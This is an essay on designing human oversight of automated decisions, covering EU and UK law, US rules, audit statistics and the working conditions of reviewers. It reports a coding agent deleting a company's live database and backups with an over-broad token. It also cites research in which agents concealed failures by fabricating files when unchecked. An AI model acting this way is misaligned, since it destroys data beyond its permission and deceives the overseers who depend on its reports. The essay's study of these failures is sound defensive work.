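Some evidence suggests that people prefer to have a human involved. In *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*, Lat mentions research in which people saw human judges as fairer than AI judges. In a 2018 study by Binns and colleagues, which Huq quotes, some people thought it unfair in itself for an algorithm to make an important decision from past data. That objection would apply equally to a loan officer who refused someone because of an old default.

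Huq also cites a 2018 consumer survey by the consultancy Accenture, in which a majority of patients preferred treatment by a doctor in person to virtual care. This result is almost irrelevant to whether patients prefer a human to a machine, because virtual care can mean a video call with a doctor.

A more common weakness is that a survey can confuse wanting a person to make the decision with wanting to be able to appeal to a person. A loan applicant might want an answer from the software within a minute and, if it refuses her, a review by a person. If a survey asks whether a person or a computer should decide her application, neither answer describes what she wants. If she says "a person", the lender may conclude that it should hire officers to read all 1,000 files, when she would have been content with someone reading hers after a refusal. A useful survey would ask about the first decision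 and the appeal separately, and state how long each option takes and how often it goes wrong.

The mere presence of a person can also reassure people too much. On an Oxford Internet Institute podcast, researcher Johann Laux says that empirical studies find people trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is in the loop, but that this trust is misplaced if the human is not effective. An organisation could therefore satisfy public demand for human involvement, as measured by opinion polls, with a reviewer who has no effect on decisions.

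A person's preference for a human decision still deserves some weight. A patient who wants a doctor rather than a program to read her scan is making a choice about her own body, and if she understands that the program is more accurate, she is accepting a risk that falls mostly on her. Giving people the chance to be heard by an official may also benefit the public. Research associated with the psychologist Tom Tyler links it with greater willingness to obey the law afterwards, although Huq notes that later work has challenged this evidence.

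A preference for human decisions can rest on a mistake about which option is more accurate, or on the hope of talking a sympathetic official into a favour. It can also harm other people, who wait longer or lose a benefit to someone less deserving. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a machine-learning tool that was very good at locating defective water pipes. According to Huq, the city went back to human judgement under pressure from the community, and the share of searches that found a defective pipe fell far below the tool's rate. Residents had a right to a say in how the city ran the programme. But those whose defective pipes stayed in the ground longer as a result may not have shared the preference, and majority support for human judgement would not by itself show that the city treated them fairly.

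## What laws and official policies require of the human reviewer

The European Union (EU) gives a refused loan applicant the right to have a person reconsider a decision that software made alone, a right Huq argues against. A few rules go further and require a person to judge every case of a certain kind. Most of the rules below let software decide some cases first, so a lender can lawfully use the software's reported confidence to choose which files its officer reads, on conditions that vary with the country and the stakes.

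### Article 22 and the credit-score judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. One example in the regulation's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

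The leading judgment is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court. Lawyers usually call it SCHUFA, after a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender refused the claimant, OQ, a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its business customers made the decisions.

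The Court held that calculating the score is itself a decision under Article 22 if the bank that receives it "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score to the loan applicant, and the bank could not have done so because banks generally do not have that information. The Court added that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains.

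Applied to the lender, the law depends on what the officer does with each file.

| What happens to the file | Did software alone decide? | Consequence under Article 22 |
|---|---|---|
| The software approves or refuses it without the officer | Yes | The lender needs one of the three exceptions, and the applicant can ask for a person |
| The officer judges it and often departs from the software's prediction | No | Article 22 does not apply |
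| The officer signs the software's prediction almost every time | Possibly | If so, the same as for a file that no officer reads |

The judgment concerned a score that one company passed to another, so it does not settle the case of the officer who nearly always signs. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, says it is not obvious that a score is a decision at all, and notes that the Court relied on the German court's description of how banks behave. If the same reasoning covers a lender's own staff, how often they agree with the software will matter a good deal, even though an officer may agree with nearly every prediction because nearly every prediction is right. Greater accuracy would then not free a company from Article 22, because banks will draw more strongly on a better score, making it more likely to count as the decision.

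People keep the right to human intervention even when a system assesses its own uncertainty well. When a national law authorises automated decisions, the Court requires safeguards that include sound statistical methods and steps to minimise errors. It lists human intervention as a further safeguard. A lender with perfectly calibrated software would meet the statistical requirement but would still have to provide human intervention to applicants who asked for it.

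This arrangement lets some applicants get a human review even if the system did not escalate their files. Suppose the 18 unflagged errors among the lender's 920 unread files consist of 12 loans to people who will default and six refusals of good borrowers. Applicants rarely contest an approval. If half of the wrongly refused applicants ask for a review, the officer sees three of the 18 errors. Those three harm people whom Article 22 protects, but the lender must find the other 15 by some other means.

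### The attempt to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. The digital-rights network EDRi (2026) objected that the amendments would mean Article 22 of the GDPR was no longer treated as a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that the member states' governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, dropped this change in their first compromise draft.

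*Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an April note from the Council of the EU, explains that the second draft also kept the prohibition but clarified the contract exception. An automated decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it instead. This would help the lender, because an applicant could not prove the software unnecessary merely by pointing out that the lender's officer decides 80 files a week by hand and could have decided theirs.

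EU governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the European Parliament will begin once it has agreed its own position. The existing Article 22 applies until the two institutions adopt a new text.

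### The EU AI Act

Article 22 gives rights to the person a decision affects. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 instead sets a standard for the system and the people who oversee it. It covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including software that assesses whether people are creditworthy. Developers must build such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, the overseers must be able to:

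- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system safely

In *Human rights in the loop*, Crick (2026) values this approach because it addresses what oversight consists of, while other rules address only whether a person is present. Tom Crick is a scientific adviser to the British government, writing in a personal capacity.

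The Act requires oversight that suits the system's risks, autonomy and setting, and none of these abilities amounts to a general duty to approve every output. The lender could probably comply while its officer reads only 80 files, provided somebody monitors the software's decisions as a whole and has the power to stop it. A well-calibrated confidence figure would help that person understand the software's limits. But an overseer who took the absence of a warning as proof that the other 920 decisions were right would show the bias that Article 14 warns about.

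People who know about automation bias may still be prone to it. Similarly, in Jabbour and colleagues' trial, explaining the AI's deferrals to clinicians did not stop them missing treatments. An organisation could therefore teach every overseer about automation bias, record the training and see little improvement in their decisions.

The Act is much stricter about remote biometric identification, in which software identifies people at a distance, for example by matching faces on camera against a database. Nobody may act on a match, even a high-confidence one, until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it.

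The two people must check separately, which matters because a second check catches fewer errors when both people make the same mistakes. Suppose each checker accepts 30% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will accept 9% of them. If half of each checker's mistakes involve faces so alike that they fool everyone, both will accept about 18%. They may do worse if one sees the other's verdict first. The rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate there under EU or national law, even though a false match in these fields can lead to someone losing their liberty.

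The lender has until 2 December 2027 to prepare. From that date, high-risk duties, including human oversight, apply to AI systems used in listed fields such as lending and hiring. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety laws already cover. These dates come from an amendment to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026. Legislators handled it separately from the rest of the Omnibus because some of the Act's deadlines were due in August 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). Parliament and the governments reached a provisional deal on 7 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*, and the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* reports that the amendment was adopted on 29 June.

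The Act leaves much of the practical detail to technical standards, and delays in writing them were one reason for the postponement. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, complains that nobody says exactly how to carry out the required oversight or who should do it. In her view, the law requires a person who can override the system, but the systems penalise anyone who does. Counsellors in the Polish job centres faced the same kind of pressure.

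### Britain's looser rule

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lifted the general prohibition on solely automated decisions. An organisation may now let software make a significant decision alone if it tells the person about the decision and lets them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records.

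A decision is solely automated if no person had a meaningful part in it. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's local councils, explains that human review has two legal functions. It helps determine whether a decision counts as solely automated, and data protection law may also require an organisation to provide human review. The lender's officer performs the first function when judging an escalated file, and the second when reviewing a refusal by the software at an applicant's request.

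The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has come closest to officially answering whether software may choose the cases that people see. In *Meaningful human involvement*, which deals with recruitment tools that score candidates, the ICO accepts that a person is meaningfully involved if they make the final decision to progress or reject each candidate. But this involvement has to cover every candidate, "not just those who score highly". If software rejects 600 of 1,000 candidates and a recruiter reads only the other 400 applications, the 600 rejections are not human decisions.

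The same reasoning applies to a confidence threshold. The lender may use software to select which files reach the officer, but it can't count the officer's careful review of 80 files as human involvement in the other 920. The regulator also doesn't accept helping to design or configure a scoring model as sufficient human involvement. Managers who choose the threshold exercise human command, which may be the most useful oversight they can provide, but the individual decisions are still automated under the law.

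Many organisations seem not to realise which of their decisions are automated. The ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports its conclusion that many of those using automated recruitment were probably relying on solely automated decisions. Candidates will struggle to use their right to human review if the employer does not know the right applies.

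Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a stricter test. *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, which announced the committee's report of 14 September 2026, states that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop'" does not amount to meaningful involvement. According to Crick, the committee thinks reviewers should be informed and independent enough to form an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output. He adds that they need permission, practical power and enough time to act on that view.

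That kind of independence is hard to achieve, even when people judge a case before seeing the AI's answer, as in the heart-sound experiment. People hired to check answers may also use AI to do the checking. McClune cites a September 2026 report by the news site 404 Media that several contractors who graded answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading.

The committee recommends that the government use its existing powers under the UK GDPR to write this test into the rules, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. People would also have to receive enough information to challenge an automated decision effectively. Witnesses had told the committee that Britain's "deregulatory" approach would fail to deal with harms on the scale that AI makes possible, according to Computer Weekly's *UK's 'deregulatory' AI approach won't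 protect human rights*, but the regulator told it that the privacy challenges were not "insurmountable under the current legislation". These are only recommendations, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* notes that the government's deadline to respond passed without any commitments.

### American states

American bills describe the human's role in many ways. SSRC's *Co-opting or centering the human worker in the digital age*, an overview of this legislation, finds bills that forbid businesses from "solely relying" on AI, require a human to be the "final" decision-maker, or call for "oversight", "review" or "meaningful review". Some leave it unclear whether a person takes part from the start or only on appeal. The lender's officer may have to sign all 1,000 files if a bill requires a human to make the final decision, but may never see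 most of them if it requires review only on appeal.

Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in 2026, bars health insurers from denying a claim as medically unnecessary until a medical director has reviewed it individually. The director must use independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. This review is required however confident the insurer's software is that the claim should be denied.

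The Arizona rule covers only denials, so an insurer can still approve claims automatically. This distinction makes sense if a wrongful denial harms the patient far more than a wrongful approval harms the insurer. An insurer that counted only its own losses would set its confidence threshold for escalation too low and send too few denials to a human reviewer. The rule prevents this by removing the threshold, so that a human reviews every denial.

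A law requiring individual review still depends on enforcement. Patients suing Cigna over its batch denials say California already had such a requirement. A signature doesn't show how long the doctor spent on a review, so a regulator would need records of which files the doctor opened and for how long.

Oregon's policy for its state agencies is more flexible. The state's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026) tells reviewers to verify facts that would cause harm if wrong, such as names, dates, amounts and conclusions. For repetitive work, such as converting scanned pages into text, checking a sample may be enough. But if staff sampled only the pages where the software reported low confidence, they would miss its confident misreadings.

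### Human judgement over weapons

The US Department of Defense also accepts that people need not approve each action, even one that may kill someone. Its Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators of autonomous weapons be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention, so a duty to approve every attack would rule out the weapons the directive regulates.

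The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. A 2018 US government paper explained that the right level of judgement can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. Human judgement includes decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control. For example, a commander might exercise it by limiting a missile-defence system to one area and one hour. Within those limits, the system fires at incoming missiles faster than anyone could approve each shot.

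Much of the protection must therefore come before the weapon is used. Senior officials must approve it before formal development and again before the forces receive it, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review if there is an urgent military need. Engineers must test it in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt, and test it again if machine learning changes how it operates. Operators need training in what it can and cannot do.

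The directive also contains something close to an escalation rule. A weapon must complete its attack within limits of time and place that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator. This rule is reliable when the limit is easy to measure, as time is, but it doesn't help when the weapon misidentifies its target. It would not have stopped the Patriot software that classified friendly aircraft as missiles, because missiles were its intended targets.

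In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) argues that the department should have meaningful human control of AI. As Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven define it, such control would not require a person to approve each attack either. It would require the weapon to respond to reasons not to fire, and an official's approval before development cannot by itself establish that the weapon does so.

### Whether oversight rules protect flawed systems

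In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and found that they often expect people to do things that, on the evidence, people cannot do reliably. He thinks such policies can also make matters worse, because an agency that could not justify a flawed or controversial algorithm on its merits may be able to adopt it by promising that a person will supervise it.

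The Polish profiling tool formally had this kind of human oversight, but counsellors hardly ever used their power to change a result. The call workers in Allegheny County, who had good information of their own, did provide some protection. Both offices would satisfy a law that only requires a reviewer.

Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify giving software any part in the decision and show evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public could then examine the agency's case, and the agency could proceed only with democratic approval. The usual rules let an agency appoint a reviewer without such evidence, leaving others to discover later whether the reviewer catches errors.

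One possible reply to Green's criticism is that people in these systems do more than correct errors. As Crick explains, *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by Crootof and colleagues, lists several other roles, including justifying decisions, bearing accountability and deliberately slowing a process down. A reviewer who rarely catches a mistake might still be worth having for one of these purposes. This answers only part of the criticism, because an agency that wants a reviewer to bear accountability should say so and not claim that the reviewer makes the algorithm safe. EU law lets online platforms remove content automatically if qualified staff handle complaints afterwards, and Verfassungsblog (2025) similarly questions whether this human review provides real accountability or is largely symbolic.

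Another reply is that the institution may be at fault rather than the reviewer. Crick describes Laux's *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2024) as shifting attention to the competence, information and incentives that an organisation provides. If oversight depends on these, poor results under bad conditions do not show that it must fail. That is a good reason to improve the conditions, but it also supports Green's demand for evidence, because someone still has to check whether the improvements worked.

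A more practical objection is that the evidence is hard to gather. The Swedish breast-screening trial needed more than 100,000 women and several years to test one way of sharing work between software and radiologists, and a small agency can't do anything similar. But it could give its reviewers 50 files with known errors. If they caught 30, the agency could conclude with 95% confidence that reviewers like these catch between 46% and 72% of such errors under those conditions. That range is wide, but it is enough to reject a claim that the reviewers catch nearly everything.

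Green's test would apply to agencies that introduce software, but officials who decide without it would not have to prove that they decide well. An agency might then keep a slow and prejudiced manual process because it could not afford to gather the evidence needed to replace it. Applying the same test to the existing process would remove this imbalance and require the agency to show how often its own staff are wrong.

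## Ways to design human oversight

Most oversight laws set minimum requirements and let organisations decide which cases people read and when. Organisations can use any of five arrangements or combine them. The table compares the five for the lender, assuming its software would get 42 of the week's 1,000 applications wrong, 24 among the 80 it escalates and 18 among the other 920.

| Arrangement | Procedure | Errors it can catch | Cost to the lender | When it fails |
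|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every decision | Nothing takes effect until the officer has judged it | All 42, if the officer recognises them | 100 hours a week | The officer signs by routine, or errors are too rare to notice |
| Review of escalated cases | The officer decides the 80 low-confidence files | Up to 24 | 8 hours | The software is confident when it is wrong |
| Escalation plus random audit | The same, and an auditor rereads 50 of the other 920 files | Up to 24, plus about one of the other 18 | 13 hours | The auditor misses errors, or nobody acts on the findings |
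| Live monitoring with power to stop | The software acts while a person watches and can halt it | Faults that show while there is still time to act | Someone on watch whenever the software runs | Harm comes too fast, or attention lapses |
| Appeal after the decision | An officer decides the case afresh if the applicant objects | Wrong refusals that applicants contest | Depends on the number of appeals | People do not appeal, or the harm is permanent |

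Requiring a person to approve every decision could catch the most errors, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that approval becomes rubber-stamping when the volume is high. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), a study of content moderation, also says that such arrangements don't scale, because a person has to make each decision.

The random audit corrects only about one unflagged error a week. Its main use is to show how many others there are and what they have in common.

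Live monitoring is better suited to faults that build up, such as a data feed that starts returning zeros, than to single wrong decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that the monitor needs a signal that separates bad actions from unusual ones. For example, a run of refusals may mean that the software has broken or that a large local employer has closed.

Appeals can bring in facts the software never had, but people appeal only when they suspect a mistake. A woman whose scan was wrongly cleared has no reason to object until she has symptoms.

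### Choosing from four facts about a decision

Whether a person should check a decision before it takes effect depends on the cost of an error, whether someone can undo it, how much time there is, and whether the reviewer has information that the system lacks. All four fit into one condition. A prior check is worthwhile when

q × d × L > c + (1 − q) × f × M.

Here q is the chance that the system is wrong, d is the chance that the reviewer catches an error, and f is the chance that the reviewer reverses a right decision. L is the loss avoided by catching an error in time, M is the loss from a mistaken reversal, and c is the cost of the review. The earlier escalation formula is the special case in which L and M are equal and the reviewer judges right and wrong decisions equally well.

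An officer who reviews the lender's 920 unescalated files and recognises 60% of the 18 errors will catch about 11. If reversing a correct decision does as much harm as missing an error, reversing 11 of the 902 correct decisions would cancel the benefit, even without counting the officer's time.

L is higher for more serious errors, but it counts only the loss that a later correction couldn't recover. Suppose a wrong refusal does an applicant as much harm as the cost of 20 reviews if it stands, but only 2 if an appeal reverses it within a week. Catching the error before the decision is issued would then prevent a loss of 20 for someone who would never appeal, but only 2 for someone certain to appeal successfully.

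How often reviewers catch the system's errors, and how often they object to correct answers, depends on their time and information. A reviewer with too little time catches few errors, even serious ones. A reviewer who sees only the system's answer may object just as often when it is right as when it is wrong. In a yes-or-no decision where both kinds of error are equally bad, such a reviewer makes the results worse whenever the system is right more than half the time, because they overturn more correct answers than wrong ones.

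If an error would be serious and permanent, an informed person should approve the decision before it takes effect, provided they have time to judge the case. If a later correction can repair most of the harm, escalation with a random audit and a right of appeal is usually cheaper and protects people adequately. When a system must act faster than anyone can judge, people have to set its limits beforehand, and monitoring can contain only damage that builds up over time. A prior check is unlikely to help if the reviewer neither knows more than the system nor interprets the evidence better. The organisation should then give the reviewer better evidence or spend the money on testing the system.

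| | Loan refusal | Cancer scan | Deletion of a live database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of an error | Moderate, sometimes severe for the applicant | Possibly a life | Possibly the business |
| Can someone undo it? | Mostly, after a prompt appeal | A false alarm, yes; a missed cancer, only in part | Only with a recent, separate backup |
| Time available | Days | Days | Seconds if the agent acts alone, but waiting costs little |
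| What the reviewer can add | Facts from the applicant | Reported symptoms and a separate reading of the image | Whether anybody wanted the data deleted |
| Choice | Escalation, random audit and appeal | A radiologist for every scan, a second for high-risk ones, and follow-up | A technical block that only an informed person can lift |

The loan process relies mainly on appeals, rather than prior checks, to correct mistakes, so the refusal letter should explain how to appeal and what evidence would matter. If refused applicants rarely appeal, the officer should read more refusals before they go out, starting with those where a mistake would do the most harm.

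For the cancer scan, the choice follows the procedure of the Swedish trial, with a cancer registry doing the work that appeals cannot.

The database example happened on 24 April 2026, when a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to the company's founder, Jer Crane, it was working in a test environment when it encountered a problem with its credentials. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that it then used an access token that was meant for a limited function but gave it broad permissions at the cloud provider, Railway. A single command deleted the database and its backups in nine seconds. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's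 database (and its backups)* reports that the backups were on the same storage volume and that Railway's interface did not require confirmation.

Nobody watching could have reacted in nine seconds, and neither an audit nor an appeal could have restored the data. Escalation would have worked only if the agent had registered doubt before acting. The agent later described unverified assumptions, but this does not show that its confidence was low when it acted. Techzine concludes that the safety rules in the agent's instructions did not work as enforceable controls. The block therefore belongs in the token's permissions and the cloud provider's software, where the agent cannot skip it.

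An organisation can also change the four facts. A backup on separate storage makes deletion reversible, and a day's delay before data is deleted gives someone time to object. A confirmation screen that names the database and the number of customer records in it gives the reviewer information for judging the deletion.

### Auditing decisions that nobody reviewed

Suppose a system makes 8,000 decisions without escalating them, and 5% are wrong, as in the earlier queue of 10,000. An auditor who draws 400 of the 8,000 at random should find about 20 errors. The 95% margin of error is

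1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 400) = 0.021,

or about 2 percentage points. The auditor can report that roughly 3% to 7% of the decisions are wrong, which is 240 to 560 errors. Halving the margin takes about four times as many files. If the sample contains no errors, the auditor can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.75%, but that still allows for up to 60 errors.

These figures assume that auditors recognise every error. If they recognise 60% of errors and mistakenly mark 1% of right decisions as wrong, they will report about 16 errors, of which 12 are real. An organisation that knows both rates can correct the estimate:

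true rate = (reported rate − f) / (d − f) = (0.0395 − 0.01) / (0.6 − 0.01) = 0.05.

The correction widens the margin to about 3 points. The organisation can estimate d and f by giving auditors cases whose answers it already knows.

The system must not choose which decisions the auditor checks. Suppose its true error rate is 5%. If it supplies the 400 decisions in which it was least confident, and 80 are wrong, the auditor would estimate an error rate of 20%. If it supplies the 400 in which it was most confident, and two are wrong, the estimate would be 0.5%. The audit is meant to find errors that the confidence score missed, so nobody should use that score to choose the sample.

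An agent may also behave differently when it can predict that nobody will check its work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, cites research in which agents concealed failures, for instance by fabricating files. The organisation should therefore draw the sample after the decisions are final, using a random-number generator outside the system's control. Managers can add cases that look suspicious but should count them separately.

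### Widening and withdrawing autonomy

*Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) offers a way to decide how much a system may do without human review. One model writes answers, and a second model, the verifier, scores them and sends weak ones back for revision. The organisation chooses the score an answer needs to be released without review and how many attempts to allow. Raising the required score does not always reduce the error rate among released answers, so the organisation can't rely on the score alone to decide how much to release without review.

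Before deployment, experts check a sample of the answers that the candidate rules would have released. A rule passes only if the experts find so few errors that its true error rate is very unlikely to be at or above the organisation's limit. The method then selects the passing rule that automates the most work. If no rule passes, people handle every task.

If the error limit is 5% and only one rule is being tested, 59 right answers in a row are enough to show with 95% confidence that the rule meets the limit. If one answer is wrong, the experts need to mark 93 in total. Testing many rules takes stronger evidence, because one of them might pass by luck.

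On questions about financial reports, the share of tasks that the method automated rose from 2.5% to 24.2% as experts marked more answers. About 1.2% of the released answers were wrong. Consistently high verifier scores were not enough to justify automation, because simpler rules that released answers after such scores either broke the 5% limit or automated at most 1.3% of the work.

The guarantee applies only while both models stay the same and new tasks resemble the pilot tasks. An organisation that replaces either model should therefore return to full review until a new pilot passes. It also needs a rule for stopping automatic release when tasks change gradually. For example, it could audit 400 decisions a month and stop automatic release if it finds 29 or more errors. At a true error rate of 5%, this would happen by chance in about 3% of months; at 10%, it would happen in about 98%. If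 auditors miss some errors, the threshold would need to be lower.

Companies often expand AI agents' autonomy less formally. In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, Babak Hodjat of the technology company Cognizant says that the company delegates more to its agents as its trust in them grows. If few people are checking for errors, the fact that nobody has noticed one is weak evidence that the agents can be trusted.

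### Working conditions for reviewers

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites four conditions that Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for effective oversight. These conditions, all of which an employer influences, are that the overseer can change what happens, has access to the relevant information, stays attentive and independent, and intends to do the job well.

Anthropic tested reviewers' attention by having 1,053 paid testers approve or refuse Claude Code's actions. Anthropic reports that the researchers replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and that testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real developers, so the absolute figures may be too low, but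 the decline agrees with the older research on vigilance.

| Condition | What the employer does | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence | Gives reviewers sources that the system did not use | The Allegheny County records support it; judging first did not help in the heart-sound experiment |
| Caseload limits | Caps the number of cases and schedules breaks | Anthropic's test shows a decline over a session, but did not test a cap |
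| Authority to refuse without penalty | Does not count a reasonable objection against the reviewer's output | Mostly proposed; the Polish job centres suggest what happens without it |
| Planted test cases | Mixes known errors into the work and counts how many reviewers catch | Tested as a way to measure reviewers; less evidence that it improves them |
| Practice without the AI | Has reviewers regularly do the whole task themselves | Proposed as protection against lost skill |
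| Rules for changing autonomy | Fixes in advance what evidence widens or withdraws it | Cho and Sun tested a rule for widening; the withdrawal rule above is only a proposal |

A right to refuse does little good if using it damages the reviewer's career. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore recommends that reviewers be able to override a system without being penalized under a productivity target. Dan Leiva, a consultant interviewed by TechTarget, similarly says that nobody will press the red button to stop an AI system if there is a penalty for pressing it. These are recommendations rather than test results, but a lender could check whether its officers' pay or promotion depends on how many files they process per hour.

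Planted cases must resemble real errors, and the organisation must prevent them from taking effect. Airport security already does this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving reviewers who miss planted cases a break, a different task or retraining. They also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which an employer could misuse in performance reviews, and that people adapt to whatever an employer measures. For example, an officer whose manager checks how long each file stays open can leave a file open without reading it.

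Practice without the AI takes working time and sometimes reduces accuracy. The lender's officer would spend two hours a week deciding 20 files without seeing the software's predictions. To limit the risk to applicants, a second person can compare the officer's decisions with the predictions before any letters go out. The comparison also shows whether the officer's judgement is getting worse, which the override records cannot show.

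### How overseeing agents can weaken the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agents expose the limits of human attention, and that overseeing them for long periods also erodes the abilities that oversight requires.

A person using an agent has to pursue their own goal, follow a long series of plans and actions, and judge whether each request is safe. After dozens of requests, they approve out of habit. They also do less of the work themselves, so they get worse at recognising a bad plan. If the developer then treats approvals as evidence of success when training the next version, the agent may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve, which make careful review even less likely.

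The evidence for these steps is uneven. Anthropic's test measured the decline over a session, and accident research supports the claim that long passive monitoring is dangerous. The evidence on lost skill is less direct. It includes developers' own accounts and a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but that study did not measure oversight. The training cycle is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a possibility and do not measure it.

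The paper considers the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. It replies that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person must authorise while the work continues. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. The paper also agrees that better explanations and logs help, but argues that they won't solve the problem, because explanations can increase misplaced trust and no interface removes the fatigue of a long session.

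Mitchell and colleagues suggest changes to both the agent and the job of overseeing it. An agent could complete a logical unit of work and present it for one review instead of making many small requests. Before a consequential step, it could ask the user what assumption the approval depends on. Employers could make sure that whoever approves the work does not benefit from its approval. Mitchell and colleagues draw many of these ideas from research on other kinds of automation and mark some as new, including a proposal to track whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user tires.

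Developers can break the suspected training cycle without waiting for all the evidence. Before they train on users' approvals, they can have rested experts re-examine a random sample of the actions users reviewed. If users approved 97% of the sample and the experts would have approved only 90%, training on the users' approvals would reward some actions that it should discourage.

### Institutions that expect overseers to err

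*Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) proposes designing institutions on the assumption that overseers will sometimes fail, since better working conditions will not make every reviewer competent or honest. The idea comes from democratic theory. Elections, courts and divided powers reflect distrust of officials, and citizens have better reason to trust a government that accepts such limits.

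Laux applies this both to people who help make a decision and to those who review it afterwards through audits or appeals. He proposes six principles:

- Justification: the organisation shows that its overseers are competent, preferably by testing how well they work with the system.
- Periodical mandates: auditors rotate, so that they do not come to depend on repeat business from the company they audit.
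- Collective decisions: several people judge a case together, since one person is easier to corrupt and individual biases may cancel out.
- Limited competence of institutions: no oversight body holds all the power, and bodies with similar technical skill check one another.
- Justiciability and accountability: affected people can appeal or go to court, and overseers may be liable for negligent or deliberate failures.
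- Transparency: the organisation publishes how its oversight works, how well overseers perform in tests and whether they use AI themselves.

The principles can conflict. Rotating auditors makes them harder to capture, but the new auditors must learn the system. Groups can amplify their members' errors as well as cancel them. The EU's AI Act requires two people to verify biometric matches, but Laux thinks two are almost always too few to improve judgement by pooling their views, and suggests adding a third. If three people are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 90% of the time. The gain shrinks if all three start from the same software recommendation.

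Laux expects the principles to improve overseers' incentives but is less certain that they will improve overseers' competence. He argues from political theory and does not test the principles on AI systems. Still, the principles address a failure in the Robodebt scheme that better training would not have fixed. Tribunals decided individual cases correctly, but the department kept using the same method. If a regulator had published the tribunals' findings and had the power to suspend the method, their decisions could have protected people who never appealed.

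Appeals need particular care. Laux suggests that untrained reviewers who must choose between an AI's prediction and a colleague's judgement may lean towards the AI. The lender could ask its appeal officer to start from the applicant's new evidence, and use cases whose correct outcome is known to test whether showing the software's prediction improves or worsens decisions.

### When to remove the reviewer

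*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) defines effective oversight as reducing harm, including harm introduced by human intervention. By that standard, a reviewer who introduces more errors than they correct should not be able to reverse decisions. Laux notes that the European Parliament proposed a similar limit in 2023, under which overseers would not interfere with an AI system if doing so increased risks or worsened performance. Aviation already has safety restrictions on manual control. Some of Airbus's automated systems can override a pilot's input to prevent an error, although Boeing's approach let pilots override the automation.

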